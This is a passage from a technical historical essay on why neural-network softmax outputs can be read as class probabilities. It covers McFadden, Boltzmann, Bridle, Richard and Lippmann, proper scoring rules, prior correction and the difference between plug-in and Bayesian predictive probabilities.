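The number σ is larger when the unseen terms vary less. As σ grows, the probability of the option with the highest v approaches one.

Psychologists had earlier treated each person's choice as inherently random. In McFadden's model, commuters know which option they will choose, and the probability reflects the analyst's incomplete information about them. Likewise, a medical classifier's output of 0.7 describes all patients with the same recorded measurements.

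A well-known weakness of McFadden's derivation is that the ratio of two options' probabilities depends only on those two options. Suppose half of commuters drive and half take a red bus, and the city then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. If every v stays the same, the formula gives each option a probability of one third, although half of commuters should still drive and the rest should split between the two buses. This happens because the derivation treats the unseen terms for the two buses as independent, when someone who likes one bus will like the other.

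A classifier can avoid this mistake. If its designers split the class "bus" into "red bus" and "blue bus", each new class has half the old prior, and Bayes' rule lowers its logit by log 2. Softmax then gives 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. McFadden's later models similarly keep the exponential formula but let each option's score depend on the other options. As with the sigmoid, the restriction comes from how the scores are calculated.

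### The Boltzmann distribution

Physicists had the formula before any of these statisticians. In 1868 Ludwig Boltzmann used it to describe a gas in thermal equilibrium, and Josiah Willard Gibbs developed its modern general form in 1902. If state i of a physical system has energy Eᵢ, the probability of finding the system in that state is

pᵢ = exp(−Eᵢ/kT) / Σⱼ exp(−Eⱼ/kT)

where T is the temperature and k is a constant of nature. Each logit is therefore −Eᵢ/kT, and states with lower energy are more probable. For a large collection of particles, pᵢ is also the fraction of particles in state i. Among all the distributions with a given average energy, this one has the highest entropy.

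Machine-learning engineers took the word "temperature" from here. Doubling T halves every logit, so a hotter system spreads more evenly over its states.

The softmax function's resemblance to the Boltzmann distribution gives no physical support for reading a network's outputs as probabilities. Physicists can measure a system's energies and temperature, calculate the probabilities, and check them against observations such as the brightness of spectral lines. Nobody measures an image classifier's logits independently. Training fits the logits, including their scale, to the labels, so the formula alone makes no testable prediction.

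### Bridle's normalised exponential

John Bridle, a speech researcher at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment in Malvern, England, brought the softmax formula into mainstream neural-network practice in two papers written in 1989 and published in 1990. In *Training Stochastic Model Recognition Algorithms as Networks* (1990), he started by assuming that a classifier should output the posterior probability of each class, so its outputs must be positive and sum to one for every input.

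Sigmoid outputs always lie between zero and one, which Bridle considered appropriate for separate yes/no events. When exactly one of N classes is correct, the outputs must also sum to one, and separate sigmoids do not ensure this. For example, logits of (2, 1, 0) give sigmoid outputs of 0.881, 0.731 and 0.5, which sum to 2.11. Dividing each by the total would give 0.417, 0.346 and 0.237, which sum to one but no longer have the simple connection with Bayes' rule.

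Bridle solved this by exponentiating the values and then normalising them. He noted that this "normalised exponential" keeps the ranking of its inputs and is a differentiable version of "winner-take-all", the operation that gives 1 to the largest value and 0 to the others, so that (2, 1, 0) becomes (1, 0, 0). The output of winner-take-all stays constant until two values tie and then jumps, so backpropagation has no useful slope. The exponential version changes smoothly and approaches winner-take-all as the gaps between the logits grow. Bridle therefore called it "softmax". The name is slightly misleading, since the function softens the choice of the largest value and not the value itself.

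Bridle pointed out that the exponentials are unnecessary if a system already computes a positive likelihood for each class. Dividing the likelihoods by their sum gives the class posteriors if the classes are equally common and the likelihoods are correct. This is the same as applying softmax to the log-likelihoods.

Before Bridle, Eyal Yair and Allen Gersho had trained a network with a probability-based loss for mutually exclusive classes. Bridle named their "Boltzmann Perceptron Network" of 1988 as an exception to the usual practice of using separate sigmoids. In *Transforming Neural-Net Output Levels to Probability Distributions*, Denker and LeCun preferred to treat the trained network as a preprocessor for a separate statistical stage rather than build the probability constraint into the network.

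### "Natural partners"

Softmax also combines well with cross-entropy. Let c be the correct class, so that the loss is −log p_c. Raising a class's own logit increases its output, and raising any other logit reduces it:

∂p_c/∂a_c = p_c(1 − p_c)

∂p_c/∂aⱼ = −p_c pⱼ for every other class j

The slope of the loss with respect to p_c is −1/p_c. Multiplying by this cancels the factor p_c in both lines:

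∂(−log p_c)/∂a_c = p_c − 1

∂(−log p_c)/∂aⱼ = pⱼ for every other class j

The target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, so both results are the output minus the target. Bridle concluded that softmax and this loss are "natural partners".

Squared error works less well with softmax because it leaves the factor in place. Suppose the logits are (10, 0, 0) and the third class is correct, so the network assigns almost all the probability to a wrong class. The slope of the loss with respect to the third logit is almost exactly −1 under cross-entropy, but only about −0.0002 under squared error. The flat ends of the sigmoid caused the same problem in networks with separate outputs, and softmax doesn't remove it without the logarithm.

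Each logit normally includes an adjustable constant, and the slope of the loss with respect to this constant is the average of output minus target over the training set. This slope is zero at a minimum, so if 30% of the training photographs show cats, the outputs for "cat" must average 0.3 over the whole training set. This agreement between outputs and frequencies is real but weak, because a network that gave "cat" 0.3 for every photograph would also achieve it.

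### Drawing labels at random

Bridle offered another way to understand the loss. Suppose the network's user draws a class at random according to the outputs, instead of choosing the class with the largest output, so that an output of 0.7 means a 70% chance of picking that class. The chance of labelling every training case correctly is then the product of the outputs for the correct classes, and minimising cross-entropy maximises this product.

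In this account the labels need not be random, because only the guessing is random. This avoids the objection in the Cambridge lecture notes that a picture of a cat simply shows a cat.

It also shows how the loss favours frequencies over firm decisions. Suppose ten patients have identical measurements and seven of them have appendicitis. If the network outputs q for appendicitis, the chance of labelling all ten correctly is q⁷(1 − q)³, which is 0.0022 at q = 0.7, 0.0005 at q = 0.9, and zero at q = 1. Diagnosing appendicitis every time would get the most patients right, seven out of ten, but the chance of getting all ten right is highest when q matches the observed proportion. That proportion comes from the training cases, and the next ten patients with the same measurements may divide differently.

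### Mutual information in speech recognition

Bridle mainly wanted to connect networks with the speech recognisers of the time, almost all of which used hidden Markov models. Such a model describes a spoken word as a random path through a series of states, each of which tends to produce certain sounds. Engineers usually fitted each word's model by maximum likelihood, using only recordings of that word. The recogniser then calculated the likelihood of a new recording under every model and chose the word whose model gave the highest value.

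This method works well if the models can describe speech accurately. Bridle argued that in most applications they can't, and that it may then be a mistake to describe each class as well as possible, since only the relative sizes of the likelihoods affect the decision. In 1986 Lalit Bahl and colleagues had proposed training all the models together to maximise the mutual information between the recordings and the correct words. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Over training recordings xₜ with correct words cₜ, their criterion is

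I = Σₜ log [P(cₜ | xₜ) / P(cₜ)] = Σₜ log P(cₜ | xₜ) − Σₜ log P(cₜ)

If P(cₜ | xₜ) is the network's output for the correct word, the first sum is minus the total cross-entropy loss. The second sum contains only the priors. If the priors are fixed, the second sum is constant, and maximising mutual information is the same as minimising cross-entropy.

With three equally likely words, for example, each prior is 1/3. An output of 0.665 for the correct word has a loss of 0.408 nats and contributes log(0.665 × 3) = 0.691 nats of information. The loss and the information always add up to log 3, or 1.099. An output of 0.090 has a loss of 2.408 and contributes −1.309, which is negative because the recording has led the recogniser to give the correct word a probability below its prior.

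The condition on the priors matters because training could otherwise change the second sum too, and the two criteria might then favour different weights. The condition is easy to meet when the words in an experiment are equally likely or when engineers estimate word frequencies separately.

Because of this equivalence, speech engineers can use backpropagation to optimize a criterion they already had reason to use. Bridle designed the "Alphanet" network on this principle. It calculates the likelihood of a recording under each word's hidden Markov model, one time step at a time, and divides each likelihood by the total. Backpropagation can then adjust all the models at once.

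The equivalence doesn't show that the outputs are correct, because the criterion is computed from the network's own probabilities. With the true priors, its population average equals the true mutual information minus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the class posteriors and the outputs. It reaches the true mutual information only when the outputs match the posteriors, so a network can keep improving on this measure while its probabilities are still wrong.

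### The vowel test

Bridle also applied the idea to Gaussian classes, using a network whose logits are minus the squared distances from the input to a set of adjustable points, one for each class. If the classes are equally common and each is Gaussian with the same fixed spread in all directions, the best positions for these points are the class means. This suggests two ways to train the network. Within-class training puts each point at the average of its class, while discriminative training adjusts all the points jointly to minimise cross-entropy.

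The two can differ greatly when the assumptions are wrong. If the blood measurement has means of ±1 and a variance of 4 in both groups, but the model still assumes a variance of 1, the true log odds are x/2. Within-class training puts the points at ±1, which gives log odds of 2x. At x = 1 the model then outputs 0.881, while the true class posterior is 0.622. Discriminative training with enough data would move the points to ±0.25, which makes the log odds exactly right even though the groups are centred on ±1. Bridle observed more generally that the means that give correct class posteriors may be far from the true ones.

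The test used ten classes of vowel sound, each described by two numbers from Gordon Peterson and Harold Barney's 1952 measurements of formants, the resonant frequencies of the vocal tract that distinguish one vowel from another. The network correctly identified 68% of unseen examples with the points at the class averages and 78% after discriminative training. Training therefore cut errors by nearly a third without changing the form of the network. This comparison is cleaner than the one in Hopfield's appendicitis simulation, where the labels changed along with the loss, and it is good evidence that discriminative training can compensate for a poor model of the classes.

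The vowel result is much weaker evidence about probabilities, because Bridle reported only the percentage of correct choices, and a score of 78% is compatible with good or bad calibration. The blood example shows that discriminative training can correct probabilities as well as decisions, but to find out whether it did so for the vowels, Bridle would have had to compare the outputs with observed frequencies.

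Discriminative training uses data less efficiently than estimating the Gaussian distributions when the Gaussian assumptions are right. Efron (1975) compared logistic regression with that method on Gaussian data with a shared covariance. Logistic regression was typically between one half and two thirds as efficient, so it needed roughly one and a half to two times as many cases to do equally well, because it ignores the information about the classes in the distribution of the inputs. Estimating the distributions is therefore the better choice for someone who trusts the Gaussian model, though doubts about the model are a reason to prefer cross-entropy.

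### A valid distribution and a correct one

Softmax outputs form a valid probability distribution even in an untrained network. The Gaussian derivation shows that this distribution can be correct, but that depends on the logits, which a fitted model can get wrong even in a very simple problem.

Penn State's *Connection between LDA and logistic regression*, a page of online course notes, works through a two-class problem with one input and a known true distribution. The fitted logit for class 1 is −0.3288 − 1.3275x. The two classes are equally probable at x = −0.775, where the best possible classifier switches from one to the other. The fitted logit there is 0.700, which the sigmoid converts to a probability of 0.668 for class 1. A softmax layer with the same difference between its logits would give 0.668 and 0.332. These outputs are positive and sum to one, but each differs from the true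 probability of 0.5 by 0.168.

The fitted model misclassifies 22.05% of the test cases, compared with 17.65% for the best possible classifier. Most users would not know the best possible error rate or the true probability of 0.5, because they have only the labels. To check the output of 0.668, they would have to gather many cases with outputs near that value and count how many belong to class 1. Richard and Lippmann ran simulations with known true probabilities in *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a Posteriori Probabilities* (1991) and found that the accuracy of the outputs depended on the complexity of the network, the amount of training data, and how well those data reflected the true distributions.

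## Outputs as class posteriors: the proof and the first simulations

Richard and Lippmann, of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, also gave a reason to expect outputs to match the true probabilities. They considered a network with one output for each of M classes and "one-of-M" targets, which are 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. They proved that the expected squared error and the expected cross-entropy are both lowest when every output equals the class posterior, P(class | input). The expected loss is an average over the population that the examples come from, not the training set.

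This result means that an output far from both 0 and 1 can be correct, although researchers often took one as a sign that the network needed more training. Where two classes overlap, outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 can be exactly right, and more training should not change them. Even the best choice can have an output below 0.5, as when three classes have posteriors of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, yet they also often marked an answer wrong unless the correct output was above 0.5.

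### The minimum of expected cross-entropy

Take a single input x. Let qₖ be the class posterior P(k | x) and pₖ the softmax output for class k. Among all cases with this input, a proportion qₖ have the label k, so the expected loss at x is

−Σₖ qₖ log pₖ = H(q) + D(q, p)

This is the earlier split of cross-entropy into entropy and Kullback–Leibler divergence, with the class posterior as the true distribution. The entropy of the labels, H(q), doesn't depend on the weights, so training can lower the expected loss only by lowering the divergence D(q, p).

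To see that the divergence is lowest at p = q, note that log u ≤ u − 1 for every positive u, with equality only at u = 1. If every qₖ is positive, putting u = pₖ/qₖ gives

−D(q, p) = Σₖ qₖ log(pₖ/qₖ) ≤ Σₖ qₖ(pₖ/qₖ − 1) = Σₖ pₖ − Σₖ qₖ = 0

The divergence is therefore at least zero, and it is zero only if every ratio pₖ/qₖ is 1. Classes with qₖ = 0 add nothing to the divergence and don't change this conclusion. The last step requires softmax outputs to sum to one. Without that constraint, a network could keep lowering −log p for the correct class by raising all its outputs together.

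For the whole population, the expected loss is

∫ [H(q(x)) + D(q(x), p(x))] f(x) dx

where f(x) is the density of inputs. A network that matches the class posterior at every input makes the divergence zero everywhere, so no other network can have a lower expected loss.

This is the argument that was missing from maximum likelihood. It assumes only that the outputs are positive and sum to one, and the population determines which values are best.

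The density f(x) also limits the result, because outputs for inputs that never occur don't affect the loss. *Dynamics to decision* (Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki, 2026) restates the theorem with explicit assumptions. The network must be able to represent the best outputs, and training must reach the global minimum. For the outputs to match the posteriors at every point, the density must be positive and both functions must be continuous.

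### The minimum of expected squared error

For squared error we can take one output at a time. Let q be the posterior of its class and p the output. The target is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise, so the expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term is the variance of the label, which the network can't change, and the first is zero only when p = q. The same holds for the other classes.

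*On Loss Functions Which Minimize to Conditional Expected Values and Posterior Probabilities* (Miller, Goodman and Smyth, 1993) gives the example of 100 patients with the same symptom, 90 of whom have a certain disease. The average losses for four possible outputs are below, with the fourth power of the error added for comparison.

| Output | Cross-entropy | Squared error | Fourth power of error |
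|---|---|---|---|
| 0.675 | 0.466 | 0.141 | 0.031 |
| 0.8 | 0.362 | 0.100 | 0.042 |
| 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.090 | 0.066 |
| 0.99 | 0.470 | 0.098 | 0.096 |

Cross-entropy and squared error are both lowest at 0.9, the true proportion. The fourth power of the error is lowest at about 0.675, although it too is zero for a perfect answer and grows as the error grows.

Neither softmax nor cross-entropy is therefore necessary for reading outputs as probabilities. Squared error with separate sigmoids is minimized by the same outputs, and so is the yes/no cross-entropy of Baum and Wilczek, which is what Richard and Lippmann meant by "cross-entropy". Those outputs sum to one even though nothing in the network forces them to. Squared error works despite the strange Gaussian model behind its likelihood, because its expected value is lowest when the output equals the mean of the target, and the mean of a 0-or-1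 label is the probability of a 1.

The result depends on which number the loss compares with the label. With squared error applied directly to the logit and targets of 1 and −1, the best logit is the average target, 2q − 1, which is 0.8 for the patients above. The sigmoid of 0.8 is 0.690, not 0.9. Panahi and colleagues show that for two equally common Gaussian classes with the same spread, this method and cross-entropy put the decision boundary in the same place but produce differently shaped logits. Tsiolis and colleagues do not compare such a network with one trained on cross-entropy, because the squared-error network does not define a probability distribution over the classes.

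### Earlier proofs

Richard Duda and Peter Hart had already proved the two-class result for squared error in their 1973 textbook. At least seven papers extended or rederived it between 1989 and 1991, including one by Hervé Bourlard and Christian Wellekens, who wanted to use networks in speech recognition. *Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (White, 1989), also among the seven, treated network training as a branch of statistics.

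Richard and Lippmann credited the proof for cross-entropy to Hampshire and Pearlmutter's *Equivalence Proofs for Multi-Layer Perceptron Classifiers and the Bayesian Discriminant Function* (1990). Richard and Lippmann added short proofs, simulations and a list of practical uses. They covered softmax only briefly, under the name "normalized likelihood", and justified its loss by maximum likelihood, assuming that the outputs were already accurate probabilities.

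### Losses that recover probabilities

Hampshire and Pearlmutter asked which losses have this property among those that depend only on the distance between output and target. They called such losses "reasonable error measures". Miller and colleagues dropped the restriction to distances, and their answer is easiest to understand through the slope of the loss. For an output p and target t, the slope must have the form

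dL/dp = G(p)(p − t)

where G(p) is positive and does not depend on t. Averaging over the cases with a given input replaces t by its mean, q, so the expected slope is G(p)(p − q). This is negative when the output is too low and positive when it is too high, and it vanishes only at p = q. Miller and colleagues proved that the condition is necessary as well as sufficient, if the loss must work for every possible distribution of targets between 0 and 1.

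G(p) is 2 for squared error and 1/(p(1 − p)) for cross-entropy. For the fourth power, the slope is 4(p − t)³, so the factor multiplying (p − t) is 4(p − t)², which depends on the target. An output of 0.9 is off by 0.9 for the ten healthy patients and by only 0.1 for the ninety ill ones. The fourth power gives the large errors so much weight that the best output moves from 0.9 towards 0.5.

Miller and colleagues then required the loss to treat the two classes alike, since it should not matter whether 1 stands for illness or health. This means that G(p) = G(1 − p), the condition that Hampshire and Pearlmutter had found independently. The latter also gave a family of suitable losses, for which

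G(p) = [p(1 − p)]^(r − 1)

Squared error (up to a constant factor) corresponds to r = 1 and cross-entropy to r = 0. The argument so far gives no reason to prefer either.

Some losses then in use fail the test. Stephen Hanson and David Burr had proposed raising the error to powers other than 2, and Hampshire and Pearlmutter worked out the result for a general power R:

p = q^(1/(R − 1)) / [q^(1/(R − 1)) + (1 − q)^(1/(R − 1))]

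For q = 0.9, a power of 3 gives an output of 0.75 and a power of 1.5 gives 0.988. Powers above 2 make the network underconfident and powers between 1 and 2 make it overconfident, no matter how much data it has. But the output still rises with q, so the network may choose the right class every time.

Targets of 0.9 and 0.1 also keep the output from equaling the posterior q. The best output under either squared error or cross-entropy is 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q), which is 0.82 when q is 0.9. Subtracting 0.1 and dividing by 0.8 recovers q, so the outputs of networks trained on these targets in the 1980s were closer to usable probabilities than they appeared.

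Hampshire and Pearlmutter also studied "classification figures of merit", which reward a network for making the correct output larger than the largest of the others. With unlimited data, a network trained this way identifies the most probable class only if that class's posterior is above 0.5, and its outputs do not estimate probabilities. Yet such networks had a median error rate of 1.5% when distinguishing the sounds "b", "d" and "g".

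### Proper scoring rules

Statisticians had studied the same question as a problem about forecasters. Suppose a weather forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70% and receives a penalty that depends on the announced probability and on whether it rains. The penalty is a proper scoring rule if its expected value is lowest when the forecaster announces the true probabilities, and it is strictly proper if no other announcement does as well. *On loss functions and regret bounds for multi-category classification* (2020) credits the logarithmic rule, which is the cross-entropy loss, to a 1952 paper by I. J. Good. The squared-error rule is the Brier score. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) points out that both of these standard network losses are proper scoring rules for any number of classes.

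Leonard Savage found in 1971 that every proper scoring rule comes from a convex function, meaning one that curves upwards like a bowl. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), a study of language models, uses the result in this form:

L(y, p) = −φ(p) + (p − y) · ∇φ(p)

Here φ is the convex function, ∇φ is its slope, and y is the label in one-of-M form. If the true probabilities are q, averaging replaces y with q, and the expected loss becomes minus the height at q of the tangent line to φ at p. (With more than two classes, the line becomes a plane.) A tangent line to a bowl-shaped curve lies below the curve everywhere except where they touch, so its height at q is greatest, and the expected loss is lowest, when p = q.

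The gap between the curve and the line is how much worse the expected score is for announcing p instead of q. This gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence if φ(p) = Σₖ pₖ log pₖ, and the squared distance if φ(p) = Σₖ pₖ².

This gap matters when a network is too simple to match the class posteriors. Miller and colleagues proved that training then finds the outputs closest to those posteriors, as measured by the loss. A simple network trained with cross-entropy may therefore produce different outputs from one trained with squared error, even with unlimited data. But the "true" probabilities in their proof were the frequencies in the training set, so it doesn't show how close the outputs are to the population's probabilities.

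### Simulations with known probabilities

Richard and Lippmann tested how close training gets to the minimum in practice. They generated data from distributions they had chosen, so they could calculate the correct probability for every input and plot it beside the network's output.

Each problem had a single number as input and equally common classes. In the first, three classes followed Gaussian distributions with variance 1 and different means. In the second, each of two classes was an equal mixture of two Gaussians with variance 2, centred on −4 and 2 for class 1 and on −2 and 4 for class 2. A network needs hidden units to follow the posterior of class 1 in this second problem, which is close to 1 for large negative inputs, falls to about 0.28 at −2, rises to 0.72 at 2, and then drops towards 0.

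The main network had 24 hidden units in one layer. With 4,000 training samples per class, training needed only one pass through the data. Richard and Lippmann compared this network with a radial basis function network, which adds up 24 bell-shaped bumps, and with a network that builds high-order polynomials. They first trained all three with squared error.

The outputs followed the true curves well wherever at least one class produced plenty of data. They were least accurate where data were sparse, because the expected loss weights errors by the density of the inputs. An error of 0.3 on inputs that make up 1% of the data adds as much to the expected squared error as an error of 0.03 on every input. In the sparse regions, the polynomial network behaved erratically, and the outputs of the radial basis function network fell to zero regardless of the true probabilities, because its bumps lay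 where the data were. The network with sigmoid units did best in these regions, although its loss put little weight on errors there.

The sigmoid network's outputs summed to nearly one throughout, although each came from a separate sigmoid. The other two networks' outputs did so only where data were dense. Richard and Lippmann concluded that normalising the outputs, as Bridle had proposed, might be unnecessary. They also suggested checking whether the outputs sum to one and whether each output's average matches the frequency of its class, since a large discrepancy in either would indicate poor estimates.

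These checks are nearly useless for modern networks, because a softmax layer trained with cross-entropy passes both almost automatically. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) notes that even calibration is a weaker property than matching the class posterior. A calibrated output can be an average over inputs with quite different posteriors.

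The fit worsened when Richard and Lippmann reduced the samples per class from 4,000 to 3,000 and then 1,000, and also when they cut the hidden units from 24 to 12 and then 4.

Finally, they trained the sigmoid network with yes/no cross-entropy and a softmax version with its own cross-entropy loss. All three losses estimated the probabilities about equally well. Cross-entropy penalises errors near 0 and 1 more heavily than squared error does, but yes/no cross-entropy was no more accurate there. Softmax had a slight advantage in one sparse region of the two-class problem.

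These good fits depended on choosing the step size carefully. Richard and Lippmann tried values from 0.001 to 0.5 and found that small changes affected the accuracy of all three losses. They chose 0.01 for squared error and 0.005 for the other two. An engineer with real data has no true curve for comparison, so a poor choice would be harder to notice.

The simulations show that ordinary training can approach the theoretical minimum, which the proofs alone could not establish. But the results are plotted curves from two problems, and 8,000 or 12,000 samples cover a single input dimension very densely. We can infer little from these results about networks with hundreds of inputs.

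### Rejecting inputs and weighing costs

Engineers had practical reasons to want probabilities. Richard and Lippmann gave the example of a machine that reads the dollar amounts on cheques. Having a person check a doubtful amount may cost less than acting on a wrong one, so the machine should pass the cheque to a person if every class posterior is below some threshold.

The threshold follows from the costs. Suppose a human check costs $1 and a misread amount costs $10 on average. If the largest posterior is p, accepting the machine's answer has an expected cost of 10(1 − p) dollars. This is more than $1 when p is below 0.9, so the machine should pass those cheques to a person. A score that only ranked the cheques correctly would show which to check first, but not how many to check.

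The same reasoning applies when some errors are worse than others. If missing an illness is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, a screening test should flag everyone whose probability of illness is above 1/21, or about 0.048. Choosing the class with the largest output would miss most of these people. Both calculations require the output to be close to the true probability near the threshold. An output of 0.6 that should have been 0.7 matters much less.

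### Hybrid speech recognisers

In speech recognition, engineers used the reading of outputs as probabilities to work out how to connect a network to a hidden Markov model. In *A Continuous Speech Recognition System Embedding MLP into HMM*, Bourlard and Morgan trained a network to identify which of 50 German phonemes a speaker was producing in each 10-millisecond frame of a recording. A hidden Markov model then searched for the most likely sequence of words.

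The two parts needed different quantities. The network estimates P(k | x), the probability of phoneme k given the sound x, while the hidden Markov model uses p(x | k), the density of the sound given the phoneme. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(k | x) / P(k) = p(x | k) / p(x)

Dividing each output by the frequency of its phoneme in the training data therefore gives the density that the model needs, multiplied by 1/p(x). This factor is the same for every phoneme, so it doesn't affect the choice between word sequences. For example, if the network gives 0.3 to a phoneme that makes up 10% of the training data and 0.2 to one that makes up 2%, dividing gives 3 and 10. The sound is therefore much better evidence for the rarer phoneme, even though the more common one is still more probable for that frame.

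Bourlard and Morgan tested the division on 100 sentences from one speaker, with a vocabulary of 918 words. The score is 100% minus the rate of wrong, missing and extra words.

| Network input | Outputs used directly | Outputs divided by phoneme frequency |
|---|---|---|
| One frame | 27.3% | 49.7% |
| Nine frames | 40.9% | 51.9% |

The correction produced these large gains without retraining. The division slightly reduced accuracy on individual frames, as expected, because the undivided posterior is the right basis for choosing a single phoneme. Bourlard and Morgan attributed at least part of the problem with the undivided outputs to a difference in phoneme frequencies between the training and test sentences.

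The pattern fits the interpretation of the outputs as class posteriors, but the hybrid system was no better than a conventional one, which scored 52.6% on the same sentences. After Bourlard and Morgan improved the alignment of the phoneme labels with the recordings and removed the hidden layer, the hybrid scored 65.3% on 200 sentences, compared with 56.9% for the conventional system.

Multiplying the results over successive frames raised another difficulty. When the network takes nine frames as input, each frame appears in nine overlapping windows. If the frames were independent, the product would count the evidence from each one nine times. Bourlard and Morgan had to compensate by lowering the model's probability of ending a word from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁴. Multiplying accurate probabilities for each frame does not necessarily give an accurate probability for a sentence. Richard and Lippmann therefore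 recommended multiplying the outputs of several classifiers only when their inputs are independent.

### Correcting for changed class frequencies

The same division can adapt a classifier to a population whose class frequencies differ from those in the training data. Developers often train a medical classifier on equal numbers of ill and healthy people, because a random sample would contain very few ill ones. The outputs then estimate the class posteriors for an artificial population in which half the people are ill.

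Richard and Lippmann described the correction. Divide each output by the class's frequency in the training data, multiply by its frequency in the new population, and rescale the results to sum to one. Suppose the network outputs 0.8 for illness after training on equal numbers, and only 1% of the people it will screen are ill:

ill: 0.8 / 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.016

healthy: 0.2 / 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.396

corrected probability of illness = 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.396) = 0.039

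An output of 0.8 therefore becomes a probability of about 4%. The measurements are four times as likely in an ill person as in a healthy one, but healthy people outnumber ill people by 99 to one. Someone who read the 0.8 as the probability of illness would overestimate the risk twentyfold, even if the network had learned its training population perfectly.

The correction needs only the new class frequencies, not new labelled inputs. Richard and Lippmann suggested taking disease frequencies from health statistics and word frequencies from collections of text. The correction preserves the ranking of inputs when there are two classes, but with three or more it can change which of two inputs has the higher probability of a given class, because the rival classes may become more or less common relative to each other. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review, therefore recommends matching the class proportions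 in training to those in the data where possible.

The method assumes that each class still produces the same mix of inputs. Richard and Lippmann also criticised filling the training set with examples that the network often confused. This changes the mix of inputs within each class as well as the class frequencies, so a single factor per class can't correct for it.

### The conditions

Richard and Lippmann concluded that network outputs estimate class posteriors accurately only if:

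- the network is complex enough
- there are enough training data
- the training data reflect the true distribution of inputs within each class
- the training data reflect the true frequencies of the classes

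## Two meanings of posterior: one fitted network or an average over networks

Even when these conditions hold reasonably well, training produces a single set of weights, and many other sets would have fitted the training data almost as well. Bayesian statistics accounts for this by averaging the predictions of all the candidate sets. That average also has "posterior" in its name, so people have used the word for two different readings of a softmax output.

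### Three probabilities for one input

Let D be the training set and ŵ the weights that training found. For a class y and an input x, we can write down three probabilities:

class posterior: P(y | x)

plug-in prediction: p(y | x, ŵ)

posterior predictive distribution: p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

The class posterior is a fact about the population, and the other two are estimates of it. The plug-in prediction treats ŵ as if it were known to be right. The posterior predictive distribution combines the outputs of every possible network, counting each in proportion to p(w | D), the probability of its weights given the training data. Bayes' rule supplies this probability:

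p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

Here p(D | w) is the likelihood, and p(w) is the prior, a distribution over weights that the modeller chooses before seeing the data.

The two posteriors are conditioned on different data. Observing the input updates the probability of a class from P(y) to P(y | x), and observing the training set updates the probability of a set of weights from p(w) to p(w | D). Suppose 60% of patients with certain measurements have appendicitis. Ordinary cross-entropy training produces one fitted network, which might output 0.9 for these patients. The average over networks, weighted by p(w | D), might be 0.75, but ordinary training does not compute it.

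In a literature review, Pearce and colleagues conflated the two meanings of posterior. They wrote that part of the original attraction of softmax and cross-entropy was the interpretation of outputs as "posterior predictive probabilities", and cited Richard and Lippmann's 1991 paper. But Richard and Lippmann defined a "Bayesian probability" as the conditional probability of a class given the input, and their theory puts no distribution over the weights. The slip doesn't affect Pearce and colleagues' experiments, but it overstates what the 1991 paper proved, because a posterior predictive probability allows for a small training set and the proof doesn't cover that case.

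### Three heads in three tosses

The two estimates can be far apart. Suppose a coin lands heads three times in three tosses. If h is the chance of heads, the likelihood is h³, which is highest at h = 1, so the plug-in prediction is that the next toss will certainly be heads.

For the Bayesian prediction, take a uniform prior, which treats every h between 0 and 1 as equally probable. The posterior density is then 4h³, and the predicted probability of heads is

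∫ h × 4h³ dh = 4/5

The most probable value of h is still 1, but the prediction is lower because values such as 0.7 and 0.9 also have some probability and pull the average down. Finding the most probable parameters therefore does not replace averaging. The same applies to networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is equivalent to a Gaussian prior. Training finds the peak of p(w | D), and the plug-in prediction uses only the weights at that peak.

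With k heads in n tosses, the plug-in prediction is k/n and the Bayesian one is (k + 1)/(n + 2). They differ by (2k − n)/(n(n + 2)), which shrinks as n grows. For three heads in four tosses, the predictions are 0.75 and 0.667. For three million heads in four million tosses, they differ by about one part in eight million.

A small difference between predictions near 0 or 1 can still produce a large difference in loss. After 100 heads in 100 tosses, the predicted probabilities of heads are 1 and 0.990. If the next toss is tails, the cross-entropy loss is infinite for the first prediction and 4.62 nats for the second.

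One fitted network approximates the average over networks when the data leave little doubt about the output. Bishop (1995), in *Bayesian Methods for Neural Networks*, pointed out that if p(w | D) has a sharp peak, the integral is approximately the prediction made with the weights at the peak, so conventional training approximates the Bayesian calculation. The posterior for a network typically has many peaks, but the approximation still holds if they all give the same output. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the outputs. The approximation is poor when different peaks fit the training data equally well but give different outputs for a new input.

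### Denker and LeCun's error bars

Researchers raised this problem while softmax was still new. Denker and LeCun proposed a separate statistical stage after the network. In the same paper, they reported that they had tried building softmax into the network during training and met "numerous difficulties", which they left to a technical memorandum.

Their alternative began with a network for reading handwritten digits, trained on ordinary one-of-M targets with no constraint that the outputs sum to one. They ran it on a calibration set of labelled images kept apart from the training and test sets, and plotted each image as a point whose coordinates were the ten outputs. To classify a new image, the method finds its position in this space and compares the densities of the ten digits' points there. If 70% of the density at that position belongs to 3s and 30% to 5s, the image has a 70% probability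 of being a 3 and a 30% probability of being a 5, even if the outputs themselves have different values. This is feasible because there are only ten outputs; estimating densities from the roughly 400 input values would require far too much data.

This stage replaces the network's outputs with frequencies from held-out cases. It would correct a network that consistently output 0.9 where 0.7 was right, and it needs no distribution over weights.

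The second half of the paper is Bayesian. Denker and LeCun observed that a training set never contains enough information to fix the weights exactly. Even perfectly clean labels leave some freedom if there are too few of them. Near the minimum of the loss, they approximated the distribution of plausible weights by a Gaussian, which is narrow where the loss curves steeply and wide where it is nearly flat. The variance of output j is then approximately

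σⱼ² = Σᵢ γⱼᵢ² / (β hᵢᵢ)

where γⱼᵢ is the slope of the output with respect to weight i, hᵢᵢ is the curvature of the loss in that weight, and β expresses overall confidence in the training data. A weight adds a lot to the variance if the output is sensitive to it and the training data barely constrain it. The square root of the sum gives an error bar for the output on that particular input.

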